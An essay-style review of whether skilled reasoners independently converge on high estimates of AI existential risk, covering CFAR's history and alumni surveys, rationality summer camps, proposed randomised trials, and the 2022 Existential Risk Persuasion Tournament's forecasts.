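# Do skilled reasoners independently converge on high estimates of AI risk?

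## The claim that good reasoning leads to worry about AI

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who have thought hard about that possibility disagree widely about its probability. Some put it well below 1%, while others think it is more likely than not. People informally call such an estimate a person's "p(doom)".

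Several programmes that recruit people into AI safety begin by teaching general reasoning, such as how to weigh evidence, estimate an unknown quantity and notice bias. Their organisers expect some participants to then choose to work in the field. This approach, called rationality-first recruitment, relies on the empirical claim that people who reason well tend to converge from different starting points on high estimates of AI risk (the convergence claim). If the claim is true, recruiters do not have to teach participants that AI is dangerous, and agreement among good reasoners is some evidence that the risk is real. If it is false, the programmes may still produce recruits, but for other reasons, such as the people participants spend time with.

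### The argument as its defenders put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays gave rise to the discussion site LessWrong, set out the idea in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He argued that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain when rationality spreads, because people need to be somewhat more rational than usual to see the case for them. His own organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, was an extreme example. After years of struggling to make progress, he turned to "creating rationalists". He added that not all of them would care about his project, and that this was fine.

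This premise is narrower than the convergence claim. If a cause takes unusual clarity to appreciate, its supporters will tend to be clear thinkers, but most clear thinkers won't necessarily become supporters. Similarly, airline pilots tend to have good eyesight, but most people with good eyesight don't become pilots. The premise is enough for a recruiter who needs only a few converts from each class, but not for someone who wants to treat agreement among good thinkers as evidence about AI.

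Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking skills, stated the approach more sharply in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016). She wrote that the centre's strategy was to spread "general-purpose thinking skills, not our current opinions". She reasoned that making AI safe is a research problem, and that nobody yet holds opinions that would solve it if other people adopted them. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), she added that the centre meant to give students all the information they would want, even if it might lead them towards what the staff thought was the wrong conclusion.

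Salamon's reason would hold even if the convergence claim were false, because a field with an unsolved research problem can use clear thinkers whether or not they agree about the odds of disaster. Still, many people hoped the workshops would do more than produce clear thinkers. One reader of Salamon's follow-up summed up the expected path as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk).

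Organisers of summer camps for teenagers use similar language. In *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, Davey (2018) interviewed Yan Zhang, director of one such camp, the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). Zhang said the staff talk a good deal about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but that "we don't push the students" to join it.

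### Three versions of the claim

"Good reasoners come to worry about AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

On the high-estimate version, which takes the convergence claim literally, skilled reasoners end up assigning high probabilities to catastrophe. If this is right, groups of skilled people who had little prior contact should give high estimates once they have studied the question, and the better reasoners within each group should tend to give the higher ones. The claim fails if skilled people study the arguments at length and still give low estimates, or if they settle wherever they happened to start. A defender can legitimately reply that people with low estimates haven't thought about the question for long enough only if the defender said beforehand how much thinking is enough. Otherwise, every possible response, including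 dissent, would be treated as support for the original view.

The action version is the weaker claim that skilled reasoners end up with estimates high enough to act on. How high that is depends on the stakes, whether anyone can reduce the risk, and what else a person could do with their career. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance may think it is the most important problem in the world, while someone who gives it 50% may work on something else because they think trying to prevent it is hopeless. Surveys that collect only probabilities therefore can't settle the action version, because they leave out what people think those probabilities justify. A group of skilled people who know the arguments and conclude that their effort, or society's money, should go elsewhere would count as evidence against it.

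The weakest version of the claim, the attention version, is that skilled reasoners come to take the question seriously, whatever risk estimate they reach. They read further, can state the case for concern in terms its supporters would accept, and treat the matter as open. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes how a data scientist who helps run an effective altruism group in Finland set out to form an opinion and finished without a coherent one. That fits the attention version but doesn't support the high-estimate version. The attention version would fail if skilled people gave the arguments a fair hearing and then dismissed the subject as a waste of time. It is also easy to confirm by accident, since anyone who agrees to spend weeks in a study of AI risk already takes the question seriously, unless they joined for the payment.

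### What counts as skill

Three different abilities go under the name of good reasoning here, and a person can have one without the others.

A forecasting record is a history of probabilities checked against what happened. A superforecaster is a person with a top record in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36.

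The score is much less informative about very small probabilities, as a commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* pointed out. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. The second forecaster's probability was 10,000 times lower, yet the two penalties differ by only about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the forecasters at 50% and 40%. A logarithmic rule, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what occurred, separates them better, with penalties of about 4.6 and 13.8. But even a logarithmic rule separates the two clearly only when the rare event occurs. An excellent record on next year's elections is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% one.

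In studies of catastrophic risk, a domain expert is a participant whom the organisers chose for knowledge of the risk being studied rather than for a forecasting record. Such a person may know in detail how AI systems learn but have no history of scored predictions. AI risk also has more than one kind of expert. Engineers who build AI systems and researchers who study how those systems might escape control know different things, and people often go into the second kind of work because they were already worried about AI.

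Reasoning tests include puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. These tests are the closest to what a rationality class teaches, but doing well on them, or even doing research on bias, doesn't guarantee good forecasts. A reader replying to Salamon's follow-up retold a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about his own mistake. Kahneman and a team of experts were preparing school material on judgement and decision-making, and they guessed that it would take them about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years.

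Whichever ability a study uses, the researchers must measure it without looking at what the person thinks about AI. If worry about AI counts as a sign of good reasoning, the convergence claim is true by definition. The same circularity can arise from how people are taught to reason. Another commenter on the follow-up post feared that a rationality organisation committed to AI safety would be enormously tempted to discover and promote only those methods of reasoning that favoured its cause. Its graduates would then agree with it and look skilled by its own standard.

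### Independence

Two judgements are independent to the extent that they do not share sources, teachers, social pressure or selection. Selection is the effect of who joined a group and who stayed. For example, if only people who already fear AI sign up for a course, their fear at the end did not come from the course.

Imagine ten members of a reading club who each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. All ten read the same book last month and discussed it over dinner. Now imagine ten people in ten cities who have never met, who began with different opinions and worked from different material, and who also each say 20%. On paper the two groups look identical. But if the book contains a mistake in its third chapter, the whole club has inherited it, whereas the strangers would have had to go wrong separately, ten times over, and by the same amount. The club's agreement is worth little more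 than one careful reader's opinion. (Statisticians have a formula for how quickly extra judges lose their value as their errors become correlated.)

Independence is a matter of degree, because people who study the same world should encounter some of the same facts. Agreement based on good shared evidence would support the convergence claim, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from agreement based on shared teachers. At SPARC, for example, staff may well put no pressure on students, but Davey also reports that they held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. An alumnus who worries about AI may have reached that view through better reasoning or picked it up in class.

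### Convergence, high numbers and spread

To converge can mean to end up close together or to move closer over time. A test of the claim needs to check for both, so it has to record people's starting estimates. Two groups that start at 30% and 2% and finish at 15% and 14% have converged. If both groups start and finish at 15%, they have only agreed, perhaps because they read the same things before anyone asked. Estimates can also move closer because people who argue for weeks sometimes compromise out of politeness. Skilled reasoners could also converge on a low estimate, which would refute the claim that they converge on high ones.

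"High" has no meaning until someone specifies the event, the date and the threshold. The forecasting studies often ask about a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. This category is much broader than extinction, though it excludes some futures in which everyone survives under permanent and terrible conditions. A person who gives 10% to catastrophe by 2100 and a person who gives 10% to extinction by 2040 do not agree. Thresholds of 1% and 10% are both defensible, but the same set of answers can meet one and not the other, so researchers have to choose the threshold before they see the data.

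A probability here expresses a degree of confidence. Forecasters are well calibrated if, among the many events they give a 5% chance, about one in twenty happens. Researchers can't run that check on human extinction, so they compare people's estimates with each other. They usually summarise a group by its median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted. One person who says 99% hardly shifts the median.

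A median also leaves out the spread. If five people answer 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and five others answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 5%, 40% and 90%, both groups have a median of 5%, but only the first group is close to agreement. Their averages also differ, at 5% and about 27%. For the convergence claim, the spread matters as much as the median, because a skilled group whose answers run from 0.1% to 90% has not converged, whatever its median.

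### Evidence that could test the claim

Yudkowsky himself described an experiment close to the right one, but about religion. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), he asked what one could teach students that would lead them to lose their religion, without ever mentioning religion in class. Researchers would survey the students five years later and compare them with a control group. Any hint about religion from the teacher would spoil the result.

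The same design would suit AI. A camp would admit half of its qualified applicants by lottery, leave AI out of its curriculum, and ask both those admitted and those turned away about AI years later. It should also test whether the students became better at making predictions that can be checked. If their opinions on AI changed but their accuracy did not, something other than better reasoning probably caused the change. This experiment would be harder to run now than in 2009 because students arrive having already heard that AI might be dangerous.

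Each of the existing cases supplies part of this design. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions and tried to persuade each other, so the results can show whether people with different kinds of skill reach similar estimates. In 2023, a smaller group of sceptics and worried experts debated for eight weeks, long enough to find out whether one side had just not heard the other's arguments, and to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's estimate. By 2025, some of the short-range forecasts from 2022 could be checked. They are evidence of which group better understood the pace of AI, though not direct evidence of who is right about catastrophe.

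The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts repeatedly, so it can show how their views change over time. AI models can now make forecasts too. They have no careers or friendships at stake, but they learned from human writing and are not independent of it. Philosophers, researchers and superforecasters have also all assessed the same written argument for AI risk, so their disagreement can't be due to having read different things. Surveys of AI researchers reach many people with technical knowledge who never attended a rationality workshop, and allow a comparison between those who know the safety arguments well and those who do not. The rationalist and effective altruist communities show most directly what people believe after years around this kind of teaching, but their members' views are the least independent because they share reading lists, friends and often employers.

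## The Center for Applied Rationality and the summer camps around it

Nobody appears to have run the lottery experiment, but the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had most of what it required. CFAR opened in January 2012. By 2020 it had run about sixty retreats and taught roughly 1,800 people, as Salamon recalls in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). Participants shared a house for four or five days, took classes in planning, introspection and productive disagreement, and talked over meals and into the evening. Staff later tried to find out what their former students were doing with their lives.

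Staff recalled in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* that the first workshops worked only for people who had already read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. By the end of 2013 the participants included a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. This wider mix made the workshops a better test of independent convergence. Someone who has read the Sequences has already spent many hours with an author who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, so their view of AI risk is much less independent than that of a police officer who has never heard of him.

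### The change of mission in 2016

In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety. She argued in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that the field lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters. Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", which meant improving the accuracy of people's beliefs rather than spreading a message to more people.

CFAR would now concentrate on AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. That may have been a sensible way to help the field, but it made CFAR a worse test of whether skilled reasoners independently arrive at high estimates of AI risk, because many of these people already had a view on AI or had friends who did.

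The old mission had been neutral between causes, at least officially. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, Salamon admitted that she had handled this badly with two colleagues who joined in 2012 to build a neutral organisation. That month, in a discussion that Zolayvar (2016) opened with *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, she wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help in saying it more clearly.

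The commenter who feared that CFAR would come to favour whichever methods supported its cause also argued that people who put AI first may tend to think alike, so a centre that spends its time with them could miss techniques that other kinds of people would have found. The commenter added that progress on AI risk is hard to check. Anyone can look up the global average temperature to see how a campaign against global warming is going, but only experts could judge whether CFAR was making AI safer. CFAR was proposing to train those experts, so few of them might be able to tell it that it was failing.

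In the follow-up post itself, Salamon had promised that staff would introduce students to skilled thinkers they would want to meet, whatever those thinkers believed, and would avoid any method that would work less well if students knew how it worked. A commenter on the first post who worried about pressure to accept the community's consensus suggested leaving CFAR as it was and founding a separate organisation for AI. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or staff for both. General workshops would continue, partly because CFAR needed the fees.

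Her promises to be honest with students don't address the commenter's worry. An instructor can be completely open with every student and still, over several years, drop the classes that seem to have no effect on anyone's interest in AI.

### What happened to the participants

CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more room for written answers, in June 2017. Staff read each person's answers and judged whether their current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of the 894 alumni, 159 (18%) met all three conditions. Roughly half of the alumni had not filled in the survey, so the true share may be higher.

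For 32 of the 159, the main change was in donations, where the threshold was $5,000 to charities that staff considered effective or a plan to give 5% of income. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet, and 15 had worked at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thirteen had gone on to work with CFAR or its sister summer camps.

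The staff who decided which careers counted as high-impact had just committed their organisation to AI safety. Suppose the Spanish teacher had studied the arguments closely, concluded that the risk was negligible and gone back to teaching Spanish. In this survey she would look the same as someone who had learned nothing, even though her conclusion would count against the convergence claim. The published results also contain no probabilities of catastrophe, so they bear on the action version of the claim but provide almost no evidence about the high-estimate version.

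In July 2017 CFAR also asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and completed profiles of 22. It left out five whose paths CFAR did not seem to have affected much, and two who did not reply or did not want a profile. Twelve of the 22 did direct work on AI safety. All twelve had known about the topic before they came to CFAR, and for eight of them it was already a major focus. The other four may well have become worried about the risk at or after a workshop. Of the nine doing technical work, four were influenced most by a special programme on AI, although only about one in nine CFAR programmes had that focus.

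A few months earlier, in January, CFAR (2017) had published case studies in which alumni told their own stories. Victoria Krakovna's story is closest to the path that recruiters hope for. She had not given much thought to AI safety before she attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in 2011. She then moved to Boston for a doctorate, joined a group of rationalists, some of whom she had met at the workshop, and helped start a shared house with them. Conversations with people in that group were part of why she came to take AI risk more seriously. By 2017 she had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and was doing safety research at the AI company DeepMind.

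Other alumni gave more credit to the techniques. Jessica Taylor was planning to work at Google when she came to a workshop in 2015. There she used goal factoring, an exercise in which a person lists the aims behind an action and looks for better ways to reach each one, and she decided to join MIRI instead. She estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would otherwise never have joined. But Taylor already belonged to the Bay Area rationalist community and hoped that her work at Google would help with AI safety. The exercise seems to have changed where she worked on the problem, but there is no sign that it changed how large she thought the problem was.

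One alumnus, Ben Hoffman, had come to trust his own models of the world more and to seek out a wider range of views. He attributed about 20% of that change directly to CFAR and another 40% to the wider rationalist community, but said the two were hard to separate.

In its newsletter to alumni at the end of 2017, CFAR (2017) reported that "a surprising amount" of its impact had come from helping participants use Internal Double Crux on existential risk. In this exercise, a person argues with themselves, alternating between the part that accepts a claim and the part that doubts it. Staff were impressed enough to set aside several days in January to practise it on each other. The newsletter shows that staff saw people change course after an exercise about existential risk, but a class on reasoning that left the subject out might not have had the same effect.

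### Better reasoning or better-connected friends

In January 2018, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), CFAR's largest funder at the time, recommended a grant to CFAR of $1 million over two years. It explained in *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) that it was mainly interested in workshops that introduce people to the effective altruism community and its way of thinking, or strengthen their connections with it. It hoped that people with outstanding potential would then choose careers that did more good, and it would judge CFAR mainly on evidence of such careers. Teaching reasoning skills could have helped CFAR meet that standard, but CFAR could also have met it through social events alone.

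The impact report fits the funder's account at least as well as it fits the convergence claim. Of the alumni whose expected impact had risen, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or come back for an alumni workshop, compared with 7% of other respondents, and 29% had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, again compared with 7%. Expected impact rose for 32% of people who had been involved in effective altruism or rationality before their first workshop, compared with 14% of those who had not.

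That 14% is the most encouraging figure for rationality-first recruitment, since it comes from people who arrived as outsiders. But it includes donors and people working on causes other than AI. Over the few days of the workshop, participants also learned some techniques and made friends with people who cared about effective altruism and AI, and either could explain what CFAR found among its alumni. Even the link with community involvement may not be causal because, as CFAR pointed out, people who are especially excited about these ideas may be more likely both to keep coming back and to end up in high-impact work.

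CFAR couldn't tell the explanations apart because it had no group that learned the techniques without the social contact, and no group that had the social contact without learning the techniques.

### The summer camps

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a two-week camp for mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. It began in 2016 as a European version of SPARC, the American camp whose director said that staff did not push students towards effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* records a two-year grant of $340,000, made in the expectation that ESPR "will orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact".

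The staff did not all share that aim. Owen Shen, who attended the camp as a student in 2016 and helped run it in 2017, describes the disagreement in *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*. Shen wanted the camp to produce people who would work on rationality and effective altruism. Some colleagues wanted a more playful camp where students could explore many ideas without anyone pressing particular ones on them. The mission statement was vague, so everyone had signed up without noticing the conflict, and they argued about it during the camp. Those sceptical of recruiting largely prevailed, and that year's timetable included machine learning, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing.

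Shen estimated from surveys and his own impressions that about two-thirds of the students took something useful away. About 17%, or roughly six students, progressed a lot toward effective altruism and rationality. Most of these students had encountered the ideas before they arrived, as had Shen. He suspected that the proportions would have been similar whichever applicants the camp had admitted, because about the same share would have been open to strange-sounding ideas.

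If that is right, most of the receptive students were already receptive before the camp. Shen concluded that a camp that aims for impact should give more weight to an applicant's earlier contact with these ideas, even if that means accepting somewhat less technical ability. This runs against rationality-first recruitment. He also became less sure that effective altruism was correct, and was content for students simply to become more altruistic. These are one counsellor's impressions of a few dozen teenagers, and he says the sample may be too small to mean much.

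Even if ESPR were much larger, it would not be a test of whether reasoning alone leads to worry about AI, because the camp also covers AI safety. ESPR (2021) lists AI safety among its subjects, alongside game theory and cryptography, and an existential risk researcher among its past speakers.

### Salamon's second thoughts

In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress on an art of rationality than she had hoped. She called the essay guesswork and spoke only for herself. It is still the most important document in the case, because she states the convergence claim as an assumption she used to work from. She had believed that gaps in people's reasoning made it hard for them to take AI risk seriously, and that CFAR should therefore persuade them only by making them better at reasoning in general.

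In practice, she wrote, she chose CFAR's techniques largely by the results she could see, even though she had endorsed the right principles, including "help people think, don't try to persuade people of anything". Within a few days she could see whether a technique made participants more likely to take up AI safety careers, admire the staff or defer to MIRI, but it took far too long to learn whether it had helped anyone make AI safer.

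Her main example is Internal Double Crux, the exercise that the newsletter had praised. She developed it partly by thinking about how mathematicians read a textbook. A mathematician may accept that a proof is sound but not see why the theorem has to be true, and then go back and forth until it becomes obvious. Salamon took many people through a session of about ninety minutes on whether AI risk was real. CFAR featured the exercise prominently in two of its AI programmes, in significant part because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously.

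Looking back, she guessed that it had often helped people talk themselves into things. Their more articulate side would overpower the less articulate side, even when the articulate side was wrong. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out. He went back to the work and burnt out again within a year or so. She had several similar stories.

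This is close to what the commenter had predicted in 2016, but it doesn't prove that the exercise misled people about AI. If the risk is large, a good method for weighing one's doubts should persuade many of those who try it. Salamon doesn't say how many people went in worried and came out less so. That count would help, because a method that helps people follow the evidence should sometimes make them less worried. If a teacher has kept a method because it leads people to a particular conclusion, the fact that they reach it can't count as evidence for that conclusion.

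She had also run workshops for computer scientists between 2018 and 2020, partly to recruit for MIRI. She wanted participants to see how well the staff could think, so she avoided asking naive questions about neural networks and often kept her own opinions to herself when they went against MIRI's views and seemed likely to be wrong. A participant who noticed that these impressive people all agreed about AI could not have known that she was withholding some disagreement.

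In 2025, after about five years of what she called hibernation, Salamon announced two pilot workshops of about 25 participants each, one in California in November and the other near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. They would keep many of the old classes, but she wanted them to feel more like a convention of hobbyists from different schools of thought. She wrote that she hoped to do less damage by no longer being in "emergency mode" about AI. Leah, who had been an instructor for a year, contrasted the new approach with an older one that took in thoughtful, driven people and produced "x-risk-pilled possible researchers". Leah had never shared that goal and used to describe the job as teaching defensive driving for the brain.

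One former employee warned people against attending, and alleged that in a small share of cases some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests. Salamon disputed this, and said that when she had an aim such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told the participant. Another former employee defended the MIRI workshops as openly advertised recruitment, and said they were partly meant to draw participants into MIRI's culture. This may be a fair way to hire people, but it removes the independence that would make participants' later agreement informative.

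### The missing experiment

CFAR's early difficulty in measuring its effects has persisted in newer programmes that train people for AI safety careers. By 2026 there were many of these, and critics within effective altruism complained that nobody had measured what they change. None of 17 such programmes had published a comparison between the people it admitted and similar people it turned away. Some organisers reply that they may have only a few years before AI overtakes human abilities, and that they can't risk weakening a single cohort. The critics' least demanding suggestion is to compare what became of applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, which programmes could do without admitting anyone by lottery because they already score applicants. This would be a good way to learn about the programmes' effects on careers, but it wouldn't test whether skilled reasoners converge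 independently on high estimates of AI risk. The people admitted got both the teaching and the company of others in the programme, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two.

Nuño Sempere, a former ESPR student and counsellor, had worked through the practicalities of a randomised trial in *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*. He gave testimonials little weight because almost any programme can collect glowing ones, and he thought people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done were too uncertain to be much use. An earlier CFAR study had compared participants before and after a workshop but had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to come and turning them away. Sempere also worried that if a funder accepts weak evidence now, a camp has little reason to spend years collecting better evidence.

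His main obstacle was that ESPR took only 20 to 30 students a year. He calculated that even with four years of perfect data, he could not reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and ESPR would need at least thirteen years to admit 390 students.

Large effects are much easier to detect, and if the strong form of the convergence claim is true, the effect of training should be large. Suppose that 20% of untrained applicants put the risk of an AI catastrophe above some threshold. If training raised that to 40%, a study would need about 80 people in each group to detect the change, and ESPR could have trained 80 students in about three years. A rise to 30% would require about 290 in each group. That is too many for a summer camp, but CFAR taught around 200 people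 a year and could have trained that many in about a year and a half. CFAR could also have avoided turning anyone away permanently by admitting a randomly chosen half of the applicants a year later. Staff could then have compared the two halves just before the second half arrived.

A lottery of this kind would still not separate the effect of the classes from the effect of the people students spend time with. A third group would fix this by spending the same number of days in the same house with the same staff, but taking classes in something unrelated to reasoning, such as salsa, which ESPR already offered. Any difference between the reasoning students and the dancers would then come from the lessons, and any difference between the dancers and the people who stayed at home would come from the retreat and the friendships that followed. The staff would have to avoid discussing AI at dinner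 as well as in class, which might be the hardest part of the design to enforce.

Recording everyone's estimates before the lottery would be awkward, because asking teenagers for the probability that AI destroys humanity would reveal what the organisers are thinking about. One solution is to place the question in the middle of a long list about pandemics, elections and the price of oil. Another is to ask only half of each group beforehand and check whether being asked made a difference.

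If the convergence claim is true, the reasoning students' estimates should rise more than the dancers' and end up closer together. Much of the change should come from the students whose checkable forecasts improved most. If the dancers became as worried as the reasoning students, and both groups became more worried than the people at home, the influence of the people around them would be the better explanation.

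## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can find out whether good reasoners worry about AI by asking people who already have a record of good judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better forecasts, did this in 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on several catastrophic risks, and paid them to estimate the risks and to change each other's minds. The superforecasters had earned their title by predicting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, so their skill was measured independently of their opinions about AI.

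The organisers expected the two groups to converge. But in a retrospective for the institute, Morris reported that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning about the most divisive questions, such as whether AI would cause human extinction.

### Four stages of forecasting

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's summary of the AI results, written with Hadshar, mistakenly reverses these numbers. There must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because the summary also reports answers about AI from 88 of them.

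Some of the superforecasters had received the label in a 2015 study, and the rest had done very well in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. FRI found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history. Only about 30 of the 80 experts counted as experts on AI. The others specialised in different risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, or in existential risk generally.

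Ezra Karger, an economist who helped design the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second stage, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, so that each group had to deal with the other's arguments. Finally, each team read other teams' conclusions and could revise once more.

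All participants had to forecast the main risks, including extinction caused by AI, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They explained their forecasts in writing throughout. As Williams describes in a second summary, each team also wrote a shared document with the best argument for its median forecast and plausible arguments for going higher or lower. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

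### Paying for answers that nobody can check

The organisers used part of the money to reward persuasion, giving cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. For questions that would resolve by 2030, they could also pay for accuracy by waiting for the answers and applying a scoring rule.

That doesn't work for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it.

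FRI's solution was reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other people's forecasts. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, but expects the median superforecaster to say 1% and the median expert to say 5%. She enters all three numbers. Her score depends on how close the 1% and the 5% are to the groups' actual medians, and her 10% is recorded as her own opinion. The hope is that if everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to study the evidence carefully oneself. In an earlier randomised experiment, forecasts made under this method were about as accurate as those made under the Brier score.

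The method has a weakness because a person can also predict a group's answers by knowing its habits. One superforecaster in the tournament thought the rule encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from relying on evidence that was hard to put into words. But he thought the incentives were weak enough that many participants may simply have tried to be right.

Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if skilled reasoners converged on high estimates of AI risk.

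This is weak evidence, though, because the superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only by better predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. The scoring may also have put worried people at a disadvantage. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, someone with a high estimate will predict others' answers badly in a tournament where most answers are low, whether or not they are right about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried everyone else was.

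### The estimates

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. "Extinction" includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 people, and a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last two columns give the ratio and the difference between the groups' medians.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
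|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 | 1.0 |
| Extinction from natural events such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.9 |

If a "high" estimate means at least 1%, the superforecasters' median is high for an AI catastrophe but not for extinction. If it means at least 10%, neither of their medians is high, and the AI experts' median is high only for catastrophe.

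Participants disagreed more than the medians show. One reported putting extinction from AI at 22%, and another recalled a teammate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. The top scorers' medians also give a rough idea of the spread. The median for the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters was about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, and the median for the best-scoring AI experts was about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts. The full report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also gives 95% confidence intervals, but these show how precisely the researchers know the median, not how widely participants disagreed, as readers worked out in the comments on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The intervals can therefore be narrow despite wide disagreement. For extinction from any cause, the top of the interval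 is only two to five times the bottom, depending on the group.

Measured in percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters was larger for AI than for any other risk, but measured as a ratio, it was about the same for nuclear risk. The ratio for pathogens was much larger, but only seven biology experts answered that question after the tournament. FRI had also kept the pathogen question out of the team discussions, for fear that participants would write down dangerous ideas.

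Karger noted that the two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural events, for which they had a long historical record to work from. If experts were just bad at handling small probabilities, they should have given higher numbers there too. The groups disagreed when they had to judge events that had never happened.

Like the AI experts, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics were more worried about their own subjects than superforecasters were, and people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. This makes it harder to attribute the AI experts' estimates to good reasoning about AI in particular. Experts may know things that superforecasters don't, or people who are already pessimistic about a danger may be more likely to make a career of studying it, and the medians are consistent with both explanations.

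The groups also differed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. Superforecasters expected a system with a long list of specified abilities by 2060, and AI experts expected one by 2046. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%.

Some of the disagreement about extinction was about timing. For 2030, the AI experts' median estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). For 2050 it was 37 times as high, and for 2100 about 8 times. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% and AI experts at 7%. These questions had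 looser definitions and fewer respondents, but the answers suggest that the groups would be much closer if they agreed about when powerful AI was coming.

### How far each side moved

Participants made their first forecasts in private, so the researchers could compare them with the forecasts made after debate. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts.

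The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the higher forecast was still 8 times the lower one, down from 12 times, which Karger considers hardly any convergence. The difference between the first and last forecasts would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but they weren't, because the participants had spent months arguing with each other, and Karger warned against giving the result much weight. He also thought that news at the time about growing attention to AI safety might have made the experts less worried.

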